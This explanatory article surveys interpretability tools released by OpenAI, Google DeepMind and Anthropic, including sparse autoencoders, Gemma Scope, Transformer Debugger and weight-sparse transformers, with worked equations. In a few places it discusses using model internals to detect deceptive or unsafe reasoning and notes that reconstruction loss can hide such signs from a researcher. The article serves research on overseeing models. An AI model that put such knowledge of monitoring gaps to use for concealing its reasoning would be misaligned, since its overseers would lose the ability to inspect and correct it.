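# Open interpretability tools released by frontier AI developers: what they contain and how much they help outside alignment research

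## What is an open interpretability tool, and what has been released?

An open interpretability tool is a program, trained network or website that lets people outside an AI company study how a language model works inside. Since 2024, three of the leading AI developers, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, have released free tools of this kind. The tools are part of mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to identify the mechanisms a neural network has learned. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) consider a network's decisions understood when people can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it more precisely.

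The field matters to alignment research, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, because a model's answers don't fully show how it produced them. Developers commonly train a model on human judgements of its answers. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, point out that this can produce good outward behaviour without guaranteeing that the model's reasoning is safe. A researcher who could read the model's internals might detect unsafe reasoning that its answers don't reveal. Sharkey and colleagues want to monitor models for signs of dangerous reasoning and edit the mechanisms responsible, though in January 2025 they judged the field to be far from most of its goals.

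### Inside a transformer

Almost every current language model is a transformer. It cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it, so the vector accumulates results on its way up. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Leaving out some rescaling, one layer performs two additions:

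x′ = x + attention(x, vectors of earlier tokens)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

The attention step brings in information from earlier tokens. Sawant and Krejčí give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches the word "Aunt" again. One part of the attention step matches the second "Aunt" to the first, and another copies the word that followed it, which makes "Sally" the likely next word. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on each token's vector separately, passing it through a wide row of simple units called neurons. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score for every token that might come next.

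An activation is the list of numbers that the model computes at one such point while it processes a token. The residual stream after the tenth layer, at the word "Aunt", is one activation, and the outputs of the neurons inside the tenth MLP layer are another. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so the final vector equals the starting vector plus every layer's contribution. Most of the released tools depend on researchers being able to examine those contributions one by one.

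### Why single neurons are hard to read

The natural first step is to look at what each neuron responds to. OpenAI supported this approach early with OpenAI Microscope, a 2020 collection of images showing what activates the neurons of vision models. Willison's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* describes a later OpenAI project in which GPT-4 wrote explanations for the neurons of the much older GPT-2. A problem with this approach is that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Sharkey and colleagues note that attention heads, the parallel units of the attention step, have the same problem.

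The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more features (concepts or properties) than it has neurons by giving each feature a combination of neurons. In an example from the blog Astral Codex Ten, neurons 1 and 2 together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread", so neuron 1 on its own looks as if it responds to cats and chairs. Three neurons form only three pairs, but 512 neurons form 130,816. The scheme only works well when few features are active at once, because if "cat" and "chair" occur together, all three neurons fire and "bread" appears to be present too.

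Two papers on Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the site where the company's interpretability team publishes, shaped later work. *Toy Models of Superposition* (September 2022) used small networks in which the origin of polysemantic neurons could be fully traced. *Towards Monosemanticity* (October 2023) applied a sparse autoencoder to a one-layer transformer and extracted a large number of interpretable features. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild an activation from a few active units out of many thousands. Its units are called latents, and the full set is called a dictionary. A latent may or may not match a feature that the model really uses. Confidence in this picture has since fallen. By 2025, according to Astral Codex Ten, different teams mapping the same model were getting different results.

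### Reading, ablating and steering

Researchers do three basic things with activations, and the simplest is to read them. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a model with only three neurons, whose activations on texts about cats average [0.8, 0, 0.35]. Those numbers define a "cat" direction. Researchers can score a new activation by multiplying it with that direction number by number and adding up the products. An activation of [0.7, 0.1, 0.3] scores 0.665 and one of [0, 0.9, 0.1] scores 0.035, so the first text is probably about cats. A probe is a simple classifier of this sort, which researchers train on activations to detect a chosen property. Sawant and Krejčí stress that a probe can show that information is present without showing that the model uses it.

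Ablation partly closes that gap. The researcher removes an internal component, or sets it to zero, and watches what changes in the output. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes a project in which Arnau Marin-Llobet and Stefan Heimersheim set a single weight of a small model to zero and measure, over many text samples, how far the model's predictions move. They count the weight as understood only if someone can write a short Python function that correctly predicts when it matters.

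Steering adds something to an activation instead of taking something out. The researcher chooses a direction v and a strength α, and the model continues its computation from h + αv instead of the original activation h. Lin and colleagues show a one-line command that does this to GPT-2 while it completes the sentence "My favorite animal is the", using a direction that points away from "earth" and towards "aquatic". Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) gives an example in which the model replies by default that it has no feelings or preferences, but names plundering as its favourite activity when a set of "pirate" features is switched on.

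All three experiments require access to the numbers inside the model, and the last two also require changing them during the computation. Software such as TransformerLens, an open-source library first developed by Neel Nanda, does this with hooks, which are pieces of code that run at a chosen point and can save, alter or replace an activation. Hooks work only when the researcher or a cooperative host runs the model. The public uses Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's main GPT models through apps and programming interfaces that accept a prompt and return an answer, with no place to attach a hook. Outsiders therefore work on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, usually Google DeepMind's Gemma, OpenAI's gpt-oss, Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen. Open-weight models can be large. Goodfire, an interpretability company, describes running core interpretability techniques overnight on Kimi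 K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion parameters.

### What developers give away and what they keep

A developer with a new interpretability method can publish only a paper. Readers learn how the method works and what the developer found with it, but anyone who wants to use it has to write the software and repeat the training.

When a developer releases code, other people don't have to write the tool themselves. *Transformer Debugger* (Mossing, Bills and colleagues, 2024), which OpenAI announced on 12 March 2024, is a tool for investigating small models. A user can ask why the model produced one token and not another, and the program finds the neurons, attention heads and latents that contributed. According to InfoQ (2024), the release also included software for running GPT-2 with hooks, and collections of the texts that most strongly activate each component. Anthropic's library circuit-tracer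 draws attribution graphs, which show how latents contributed to one another and to the output on a single prompt. It first supported only a few models, but Chanin, Hanna and colleagues report in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (2026) that it now accepts any model in Transformers, a standard software library, once the user supplies a simple mapping.

Users who have only the code must still do the computing themselves, and trained dictionaries remove most of that work. Google DeepMind (2024) released hundreds of trained sparse autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models under the name Gemma Scope. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) added transcoders, sparse networks that imitate an MLP layer by predicting its output from its input. Other methods also have ready-made parts. Anthropic's Jacobian lens, which reads out the words an activation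 tends towards, has to be fitted to each model separately, and *Welcome to the J-Space* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) offers lenses already fitted to 36 models.

OpenAI has also released a small model built for study. It is a "weight-sparse" transformer, in which most of the connection weights are zero, and OpenAI trained it only on Python code. Lin and colleagues, who worked with OpenAI on a visual browser for the model, warn that they have not fully validated this work and advise caution in using it for research.

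The easiest release to use is a hosted interface, because visitors don't need their own hardware to run it. Most of these interfaces are on Neuronpedia, an open-source website created by Johnny Lin and run by the organisation Decode Research. Anthropic is among its funders, which matters because much of the public record of these releases is on Neuronpedia's own pages. The host sets the terms of access. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin, 2026), which covers pairs of models that describe an activation in words and rebuild it from the description, lists a default limit of 120 requests an hour per user, each covering up to 16 tokens.

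The companies keep private the models their customers use, along with those models' activations and any dictionaries trained on the activations. In circuit tracing, for example, Neuronpedia shows attribution graphs for both Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Visitors can enter a new prompt and trace Gemma's computation on it, but for Haiku they can only view the graphs Anthropic published, on prompts it chose.

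### The main releases since March 2024

The table covers OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. If a tool's release date is uncertain, the table gives the date it appeared on Neuronpedia. Entries in the last column are inferences from the scope of each release, not statements by the developers.

| Date | Developer | What the developer released | Model it applies to | What outsiders did not get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
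| 12 March 2024 | OpenAI | Transformer Debugger: code and activation datasets | GPT-2 | GPT-4's weights and activations |
| June 2024 | OpenAI | Sparse autoencoders | GPT-2 small | GPT-4's weights and activations |
| 31 July 2024 | Google DeepMind | Gemma Scope: hundreds of sparse autoencoders, and the research tool Mishax | Gemma 2 (2B and 9B) | Gemini, and any dictionaries for it |
| June 2025 (on Neuronpedia) | Anthropic fellows | circuit-tracer: code and hosted attribution graphs | Gemma 2 2B at first, later other open models | The means to trace new prompts on Claude |
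| 19 December 2025 | Google DeepMind | Gemma Scope 2: sparse autoencoders and transcoders for every layer, plus multi-layer tools | Gemma 3 (270M to 27B) | Gemini, and any dictionaries for it |
| January 2026 | Anthropic fellows | Assistant Axis: code, a direction for keeping a model in its assistant role, and a demo | Llama 70B | A version for Claude |
| April 2026 (on Neuronpedia) | OpenAI | Weight-sparse transformer with a visual browser | The small Python model itself | Comparable access to any GPT product model |
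| May 2026 | Anthropic | Natural language autoencoders: training code, trained pairs, hosted interface | Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B | A trained pair for Claude |
| June 2026 (on Neuronpedia) | Anthropic | HeadVis, a browser for attention heads | 37 open models | Claude's attention heads |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | Jacobian lens: code, with a hosted interface | 12 hosted open models | A lens for Claude |

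The date for OpenAI's sparse autoencoders comes from Neuronpedia's *GPT2-Small* page; OpenAI had shared an earlier autoencoder for the same model in December 2023. Meta has also released an open-source toolkit, presented in *LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024), and Alibaba has published dictionaries for its Qwen models.

Neuronpedia's catalogue, which has entries up to November 2026, lists no Google DeepMind dictionaries for Gemma 4, the successor to Gemma 3, and no OpenAI dictionaries for gpt-oss, though releases may exist elsewhere. Outsiders made the dictionaries it does list for these models. Andy Arditi made the gpt-oss dictionaries, which Neuronpedia's *GPT-OSS-20B* page dates to September 2025, and Decode Research made those for Gemma 4. The Gemma 4 dictionaries are much narrower than Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions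 and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) lists dictionaries for one layer in each of three models, while Gemma Scope 2 covers every layer of five model sizes. Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data to produce Gemma Scope 2.

Outsiders can build part of what a developer might have given them, which makes it harder to estimate how much a release helps. The estimate should compare what happened with what would have happened without the release. If the developer had published only the paper, some outsiders would have rebuilt the tool, some would have built a smaller one and others would have turned to different work. Alternatively, the company's own staff might have done the research, with fewer people but with access to the internals of Claude, GPT or Gemini.

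## How does a sparse autoencoder work, and what did OpenAI release?

OpenAI's main interpretability release of 2024 was a set of sparse autoencoders. Google DeepMind's dictionaries and Anthropic's circuit-tracing code build on the same idea.

### Encoder, sparsity rule and decoder

A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The encoder converts an activation x of d numbers into a much longer list z of n latent values, nearly all of them zero. The decoder converts z into x̂, an approximation of the original activation. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, start from the version that Anthropic used in *Towards Monosemanticity*:

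z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

W_enc contains one row of weights per latent. Multiplying the activation by a row gives a score, just as multiplying by the "cat" direction did in the three-neuron model. ReLU replaces negative scores with zero, so each latent is either off or has a positive value. W_dec contains one direction per latent, and the decoder adds up these directions, each multiplied by its latent's value. The offset b_pre removes a typical activation before encoding and restores it after decoding. b_enc sets how high a score must be before the latent switches on.

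Neither equation makes z sparse. Sparsity comes from training, which adjusts the weights over billions of tokens to minimise

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latent values multiplied by a constant λ. Raising λ leaves fewer latents active but makes the reconstruction worse. Nobody labels the data with concepts, so people work out what a latent might mean after training, usually by reading the texts that activate it.

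The L1 penalty is an awkward substitute for what researchers want to control, which is L0, the number of active latents. Training can reduce the penalty by shrinking every latent that is on, including the ones the reconstruction needs. Researchers also have to find a suitable λ by trial and error. OpenAI's version avoids both problems with a rule from Makhzani and Frey (2013):

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre))

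L = ‖x − x̂‖²

TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero. The researcher sets L0 directly by choosing k, so the penalty is no longer needed. In OpenAI's comparisons, TopK autoencoders reconstructed activations better than ReLU ones at the same sparsity, and the gap grew with the size of the autoencoder. However, TopK gives every token exactly k latents, however simple or complicated the token is, which Gao and colleagues consider "likely suboptimal". JumpReLU, the rule Google DeepMind chose for Gemma Scope, instead zeroes every value below a threshold, so the number of active latents can vary.

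### A worked example

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, x = (1.0, 1.5), and the dictionary has three latents with the directions A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). Set the offsets to zero, and let the encoder use the same directions as the decoder, as OpenAI's autoencoders do at the start of training. The scores are:

A: 1.0 × 1 + 1.5 × 0 = 1.0

B: 1.0 × 0 + 1.5 × 1 = 1.5

C: 1.0 × 0.6 + 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.8

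With k = 1, TopK keeps only C, so z = (0, 0, 1.8). The decoder computes 1.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.08, 1.44), and the squared error is 0.08² + 0.06² = 0.01.

A perfect reconstruction requires two latents instead of one, with A at 1.0 and B at 1.5 adding up to exactly (1.0, 1.5). This is the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction accuracy. If C corresponds to something the model represents, such as "this text is in French", the reconstruction that uses only C is slightly less accurate but much easier to interpret.

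With ReLU in place of TopK, all three scores are positive, so all three latents stay on. The L1 penalty has to push training toward weights and offsets that bring A and B down to zero on this input. If λ = 0.2, the loss is 0 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.50 with A and B, and 0.01 + 0.2 × 1.8 = 0.37 with C alone. But lowering C from 1.8 to 1.7 raises the error to 0.02 and cuts the penalty to 0.34, which reduces the loss to 0.36. The penalty therefore makes C's value too low, a bias that TopK doesn't have.

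### Dead latents

In large dictionaries, many latents also stop activating on any text during training. They never recover, because a latent that is always off doesn't affect the loss, so training doesn't correct it. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it hasn't activated in 10 million tokens. They note that only 12 million of the 34 million latents in an Anthropic autoencoder were alive, and in their own tests up to 90% died when they took no countermeasures.

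OpenAI's researchers started each latent's encoder row pointing in the same direction as its decoder column, and they added a second loss term to train dead latents. The dead latents with the highest scores (typically 512 of them) produce an approximation ê of the part of the activation that the autoencoder missed, e = x − x̂, and ‖e − ê‖² is added to the loss with a small weight, typically 1/32. This adds about 10% to the computation. In OpenAI's largest autoencoder, only 7% of latents were dead.

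### Sixteen million latents for GPT-4

That autoencoder had 16 million latents. OpenAI trained it on 40 billion tokens' worth of GPT-4 activations, which it took from the residual stream about five-sixths of the way through the model. Gao and colleagues also trained many smaller ones to see how the error changed with the number of latents n and the number active k. For GPT-4 they fitted

L(n, k) = exp(α + β_k log k + β_n log n + γ log k log n) + exp(ζ + η log k)

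with α = −0.50, β_k = 0.26, β_n = −0.017, γ = −0.042, ζ = −1.32 and η = −0.085. An error of 1 means that the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average activation. For a dictionary of 131,072 latents, the formula gives an error of about 0.42 with 32 active latents and 0.34 with 128. A smaller dictionary of 32,768 latents, again with 128 active, has an error of about 0.39.

The second exponential doesn't contain n, so with 128 active latents, an error of about 0.18 would remain however large the dictionary became. Gao and colleagues hadn't expected this floor. They suggest that activations may contain noise or other kinds of structure that a sparse code captures poorly. Larger language models also needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error.

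An autoencoder could reconstruct activations perfectly and still teach researchers nothing if it were infinitely wide and gave every possible activation its own latent. The team therefore used other tests as well as reconstruction error. It compiled 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, on properties such as sentiment, and checked whether any single latent could do each one. It also removed latents from GPT-2 small one at a time and measured how much of the model's output changed. Removing a latent had an effect equivalent to changing 10–14% of the next-token scores, compared with about 60% for removing one number from the residual stream, so a latent's influence was comparatively specific.

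Checking explanations was harder. One earlier study had found a unit that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "active on the word stop" covers every case where the unit is active, but it also predicts activity on all other uses of "stop". It still scored highly under OpenAI's earlier automatic method, which rewarded coverage more than precision. Gao and colleagues switched to a method that needs less computation and describes each latent by short patterns of tokens, though it can capture only very simple ones. Larger dictionaries generally did better on all these tests. Raising k, the number of active latents, improved the classification and removal results but made the latents harder to explain, so no single value was best.

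The team also replaced GPT-4's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions and let the model continue from there. Its predictions became about as good as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. The same autoencoder scored 98.2% on an older measure, which compares the damage from the reconstruction with the damage from setting the activation to zero. Zeroing the residual stream harms a model so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well. The 10% figure is more informative for safety work because the reconstruction evidently lost much of what separated GPT-4 from a far weaker model. A researcher who searches the dictionary for signs of deception and finds none can't rule out that the lost information contained some.

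OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) estimated that fully mapping the concepts in a frontier model might take billions or trillions of features. It also acknowledged that many of the features it had found were hard to interpret and that there was no good way to check the interpretations. Gao and colleagues thought most features for GPT-2 small seemed interpretable, but a large share of those for GPT-4 still responded to unrelated things.

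### What outsiders received in June 2024

OpenAI released the autoencoders for GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that was already public. The code repository, *Sparse autoencoders* (2024), has autoencoders for five places in a layer: the MLP neurons, what the attention step adds to the residual stream, what the MLP adds, and the residual stream after each of those additions. They come in two sizes, with roughly 32,000 and 131,000 latents. The repository also includes the training code and a visualizer, under the permissive MIT licence. Its example code uses TransformerLens to collect activations, and an outside developer soon repackaged the autoencoders for SAELens, a popular sparse autoencoder library.

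For GPT-4, outsiders got only the visualizer. They could read excerpts of text on which a GPT-4 latent had been active, but they couldn't check whether it was active on a new sentence, remove it or use it to steer the model, because OpenAI released neither the autoencoder nor the model. Researchers with their own large model could still train an autoencoder on it using OpenAI's method, which the paper describes in detail and the code implements.

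The GPT-2 dictionaries allow modest experiments. In one, Gao and colleagues used a dictionary of 131,072 latents. They wrote a prompt, chose a set of possible next tokens to explain and another set for comparison, and calculated how strongly each latent pushed the model towards the first set. Ranking the latents this way quickly led them to latents for profanity and for sexual content involving children. When they set the profanity latent to a negative value, GPT-2 produced much less profanity, although it still copied some from the prompt.

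### Transformer Debugger

The method for finding those latents came partly from Transformer Debugger, which OpenAI had released three months earlier. Users work in a browser and can start without writing code. They can compare two possible next tokens or ask why an attention head attends to a particular word. The tool shows an automatically generated explanation of what activates each contributing neuron, head or latent, which users can check against the texts that activate that component most strongly.

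Explanations and contribution scores only suggest a mechanism, so the tool also lets users change or switch off a component while the model runs and see whether the preference between the two tokens changes. Users can also trace connections from one component to another to piece together a circuit, a group of components that together produce a behaviour.

OpenAI's demonstration videos do this for a well-studied behaviour of GPT-2 small called indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model has to complete it with "Mary". The videos follow the "name mover" heads, which are attention heads that copy the right name to the end of the sentence.

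A user has to install the browser interface and a server that runs the model and fetches stored data from OpenAI. Mossing and colleagues built the model software for GPT-2, so getting the same view of a newer model would require rebuilding most of the tool. A user would have to adapt the software, train new autoencoders, collect new example texts and generate new explanations.

OpenAI's Superalignment team built both the debugger and the June autoencoders, and OpenAI later closed the team. In spring 2025 the debugger's repository was still online, with more than 4,000 stars and nine open issues, but its code had last changed on 4 June 2024, twelve weeks after the release. As of March 2025, the autoencoder repository had last changed on 19 July 2024. The team's closure may explain the lack of maintenance, but research code often stops changing once the paper is out. OpenAI continued its interpretability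 work. Leo Gao, who is listed first on the autoencoder paper, and Dan Mossing, who is listed first on the debugger, both worked on the company's next major release.

### Training a model to be simple

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to untangle a model after training. In November 2025, OpenAI published a method for training a model to be less tangled from the start, which it announced in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025).

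Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained GPT-2-style transformers on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the others to zero. They allowed all the weights to be nonzero at first, then gradually lowered the number until only about one in a thousand was nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few residual channels, the individual numbers that make up the residual stream. This made it harder to spread one concept over many neurons, because each additional neuron needed some of the few remaining connections.

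To see whether this helped, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it with everything outside the circuit frozen at its average value. The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary dense model that predicted code equally well. Removing the circuit while leaving the rest intact badly damaged performance, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

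The clearest example is closing a string. In Python, a string that opens with a single quote must close with one, and the same holds for double quotes. The model does this in two steps:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive on either kind of opening quote, so it detects that a quote is present. Another neuron is positive on a double quote and negative on a single one, so it records the type.
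2. In a later layer, an attention head compares the final token with all the earlier ones. The detector's output makes the opening quote stand out, and the head copies the type from there to the final token. A positive value favours a closing double quote and a negative value a single one.

The circuit has 12 nodes (neurons, attention channels, and reads from or writes to the residual stream) and 9 connections. Its main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, including those 9. Because there are so few connections, the researchers hope people could eventually find circuits like this without choosing a task first.

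A second circuit allowed a stronger test because it led to predictions about new inputs. The model has to decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. The researchers found that it measures nesting depth by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. If so, a very long nested list should dilute the average and cause a mistake, and an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should make the model treat a flat list as nested. Both happened in the sparse model, and long lists also caused mistakes in dense models of similar ability.

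These are favourable cases, however. The team chose three tasks to study by hand because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. The bracket circuit's components have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and some concepts in harder tasks were still spread over several nodes. In a forum post with the same title as the paper, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, the team writes that large parts of its sparse models' computation remain uninterpreted.

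A weight-sparse model also needs 100 to 1,000 times more computation to train and run than a dense model of comparable ability. At a fixed size, making a model sparser simplifies its circuits but worsens its predictions. Making it wider with the same number of nonzero weights improves both, but Gao and colleagues struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They conclude that nobody will be able to build frontier models this way. They hope instead to reach the level of GPT-3, a model from 2020, and look for circuit patterns that might recur in larger models.

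The researchers also connected a sparse model to an existing dense one by training "bridges", which translate activations between the two models at each step. Each bridge works like a sparse autoencoder whose latents are the sparse model's activations. In one experiment, they gave the models a double-quoted string, changed the sparse model's representation of the quote type, and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model then became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. The researchers suggest training a bridged model on a narrow subject such as deception or refusal, which could help in assessing a frontier model without explaining all of it. Outsiders could try this only on an open-weight model, because the bridges require the dense model's activations.

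### What OpenAI released with the sparse models, and what followed

Here OpenAI gave outsiders the same models that its researchers had studied. According to OpenAI's *Circuit Sparsity Visualizer and Models*, the release has all the models behind the paper's results, including:

- the model with 118 million parameters in which the researchers found the quote circuit
- the model with 475 million parameters that they used for bracket counting and for tracking a variable's type
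- the series of models that they used to compare sizes and levels of sparsity
- two bridge models and three dense models for comparison.

OpenAI also released the pruned circuits, code for running the models and an interactive viewer. The larger model is available separately in a standard format under the Apache 2.0 licence (OpenAI, *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025*). The documentation had only a "todo" note in place of the exact training settings, which makes it harder to train a comparable model from scratch. An outsider who doubts the account of the quote circuit can still test it on the original model, which was never possible with the GPT-4 latents.

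In April 2026, OpenAI and Neuronpedia released a visual browser for this model. It covers only the MLP layers and shows which residual channels each neuron reads and writes. Lin and colleagues explain that standard automatic explanations were useless at first because they described nearly every neuron as responding to "snippets of code". Neuronpedia wrote a new explainer for Python, which gives labels such as "for loop and its iterable". It also showed positive and negative activations separately, since both carry meaning in this model. For example, one neuron activates most positively on the keyword "for" and most negatively on the function "sorted".

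Outside researchers have since examined the model at a finer level than OpenAI did. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026), a study connected with the Weightpedia site, tested explanations of single weights in OpenAI's model. It did the same for two small story-writing models, one sparse and one dense, and for Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model. In the sparse models, a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights had explanations that passed the tests, a far larger fraction than in the dense models.

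## What do Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2 contain, and what did they cost to make?

The autoencoders that OpenAI released in 2024 were all for GPT-2 small. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, released in July 2024, covers Gemma 2, then the company's newest family of open-weight models. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) write in *Gemma Scope* that they released the autoencoders because comprehensive sets were so expensive to train that few researchers outside industry could work with them.

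### The first release

Gemma 2 comes in three sizes, with about 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. For the two smaller models, the team trained autoencoders at three sites in every layer:

- the combined output of the attention heads, before the layer's final attention matrix transforms it
- the output of the MLP layer
- the residual stream at the end of the layer.

In the 2B model, which has 26 layers, every site has one dictionary of 16,384 latents and one of 65,536. In the 9B model, which has 42 layers, the two sizes are 16,384 and 131,072. In both models, one middle layer has dictionaries of several sizes, up to about 524,000 latents, and three layers have dictionaries of about a million. Researchers can use the range of sizes at the middle layer to study how latents split as a dictionary grows. The 27B model has dictionaries only for the residual stream at three layers.

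The main release contains more than 400 autoencoders with over 30 million latents in total, though many of the latents probably overlap. Most users want to choose their own balance between sparsity and accuracy, so the team trained several versions of each autoencoder, for a total of more than 2,000 available to download.

Nearly all of the autoencoders were trained on base models, which have learned to predict text but haven't had chat training. Only three layers of the 9B chat model have their own. Lieberum and colleagues tested whether outsiders could use the base-model autoencoders on the chat model. When they replaced the chat model's activations with reconstructions from these autoencoders, it predicted text almost as well as it did with autoencoders trained on the chat model, but the reconstructions were less accurate. They guess that chat training mostly re-weights existing features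 and adds some new ones that rarely affect the next token. Features involved in refusing a request could be among the new ones, so the test gives safety researchers only limited reassurance.

### JumpReLU

JumpReLU is the threshold rule that decides which of Gemma Scope's latents are active. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, define it for a score z and a threshold θ as

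JumpReLU_θ(z) = z if z > θ, otherwise 0

Each latent has its own threshold, learned during training. The threshold removes the small positive scores that a latent often has when its feature is absent, which plain ReLU would keep. Lowering the offset b_enc would also remove them, but it would reduce the score when the feature is present too.

In the earlier example, latents A, B and C had scores of 1.0, 1.5 and 1.8. Lowering every score by 1.6 and applying ReLU leaves only C active, with a value of 0.2. A JumpReLU threshold of 1.6 also leaves only C active, but C keeps its full value of 1.8. TopK with k = 1 would give the same result on this token.

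The training loss counts active latents directly:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀

Unlike the L1 penalty, the L0 term ‖z‖₀ doesn't reward the autoencoder for shrinking a latent that stays on. The difficulty is in learning θ. Training works by following the slope of the loss, and on any single token a tiny change in a threshold almost never switches a latent on or off, so the slope is zero. Over many tokens, a few scores do lie right at the threshold, and the slope of the average loss is

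dL/dθ = (r − λ) p(θ)

where p(θ) measures how many scores fall near the threshold, and r is the reconstruction accuracy lost, on average, by switching off a latent whose score is exactly there. If r is smaller than λ, the latent isn't worth its penalty and training raises the threshold. The team estimates this slope from the scores that fall in a narrow window around θ.

In tests on Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU autoencoders reconstructed activations at least as accurately as TopK ones at the same sparsity, and often slightly more accurately. They also train faster because they don't have to sort the scores. Human raters found latents from both about equally easy to interpret. A few JumpReLU latents are active on more than 10% of tokens and tend to be hard to interpret, but they make up less than 0.06% of a dictionary of 131,072. JumpReLU's developers ran these comparisons themselves.

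### What Gemma Scope 2 adds

Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025, covers all five sizes of Gemma 3 (270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B parameters), each in a base and a chat version. Google DeepMind had by then moved its own researchers away from basic work on sparse autoencoders. The release is nevertheless much broader than the first one, as the list in Google DeepMind's technical paper shows:

| Tool | Layers | Widths | Target L0 |
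|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoders at three sites | Every layer | 16k, 262k | 10, 100 |
| Autoencoders at three sites | Four chosen layers | 16k, 64k, 262k; also 1M for the residual stream | 10, 50, 150 |
| Transcoders, with and without skip connections | Every layer | 16k, 262k | 10, 100 |
| Transcoders, with and without skip connections | Four chosen layers | 16k, 64k, 262k | 10, 50, 150 |
| Crosscoders | Four chosen layers together | 64k, 262k, 512k, 1M | 50, 150 |
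| Cross-layer transcoders (270M and 1B only) | All layers together | 262k, 512k | 50, 150 |

The 262k width is 2¹⁸ (262,144) latents, which the technical paper abbreviates to 256k. The four chosen layers are about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through each model. Because the average number of active latents never exactly matches its target, Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* sorts the dictionaries into three bands: small (10–20 active latents), medium (30–60) and big (90–150).

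The team replaced the λ‖z‖₀ penalty with λ(2/L*)(‖z‖₀ − L*)², which grows as the number of active latents moves away from the target L* in either direction. They also added a penalty on latents that are active too often. A strong version of this second penalty could eliminate every latent active on more than 10% of tokens, which fixed the drawback of the first release.

The chat models now have full coverage. The team further trained each base model's dictionary on Gemma's own replies to prompts from two public collections of chatbot conversations. Because each chat dictionary starts from a base one, researchers can compare the two latent by latent to look for what chat training changed.

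### Transcoders and crosscoders

An autoencoder on an MLP layer's output splits the result into latents, but it gives no account of how the layer got from its input to that result. A transcoder takes the vector x that enters the MLP layer and predicts what comes out:

z = JumpReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

ŷ = W_dec z + b_dec

Transcoder training minimises ‖MLP(x) − ŷ‖² plus a sparsity penalty. Each latent reads one direction from the residual stream and writes another. If a researcher holds the attention patterns fixed, an early latent's direct effect on a later latent's score is, apart from some rescaling, the early latent's value multiplied by how closely the direction it writes matches the direction the later one reads. The MLP's own neurons don't allow such a simple calculation, so transcoders are convenient for tracing circuits.

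Google DeepMind's first attempt at transcoders was a single set for Gemma 2 2B, included in Gemma Scope. At the same sparsity, these transcoders harmed the model's predictions more than autoencoders on the MLP output did. An earlier study of GPT-2 small had found the opposite. Lieberum and colleagues listed several possible reasons for the conflicting results, including differences between the models and a mistake in one of the implementations.

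For Gemma 3, the team trained each transcoder both with and without a skip connection, an extra matrix that maps the input straight to the output:

ŷ = W_dec z + b_dec + W_skip x

Part of an MLP layer's computation is close to linear, so a single matrix can approximate it. The skip connection's matrix, W_skip, handles that part, and the latents can then represent the rest. Skip connections improved reconstruction, and Google DeepMind recommends the versions that have them.

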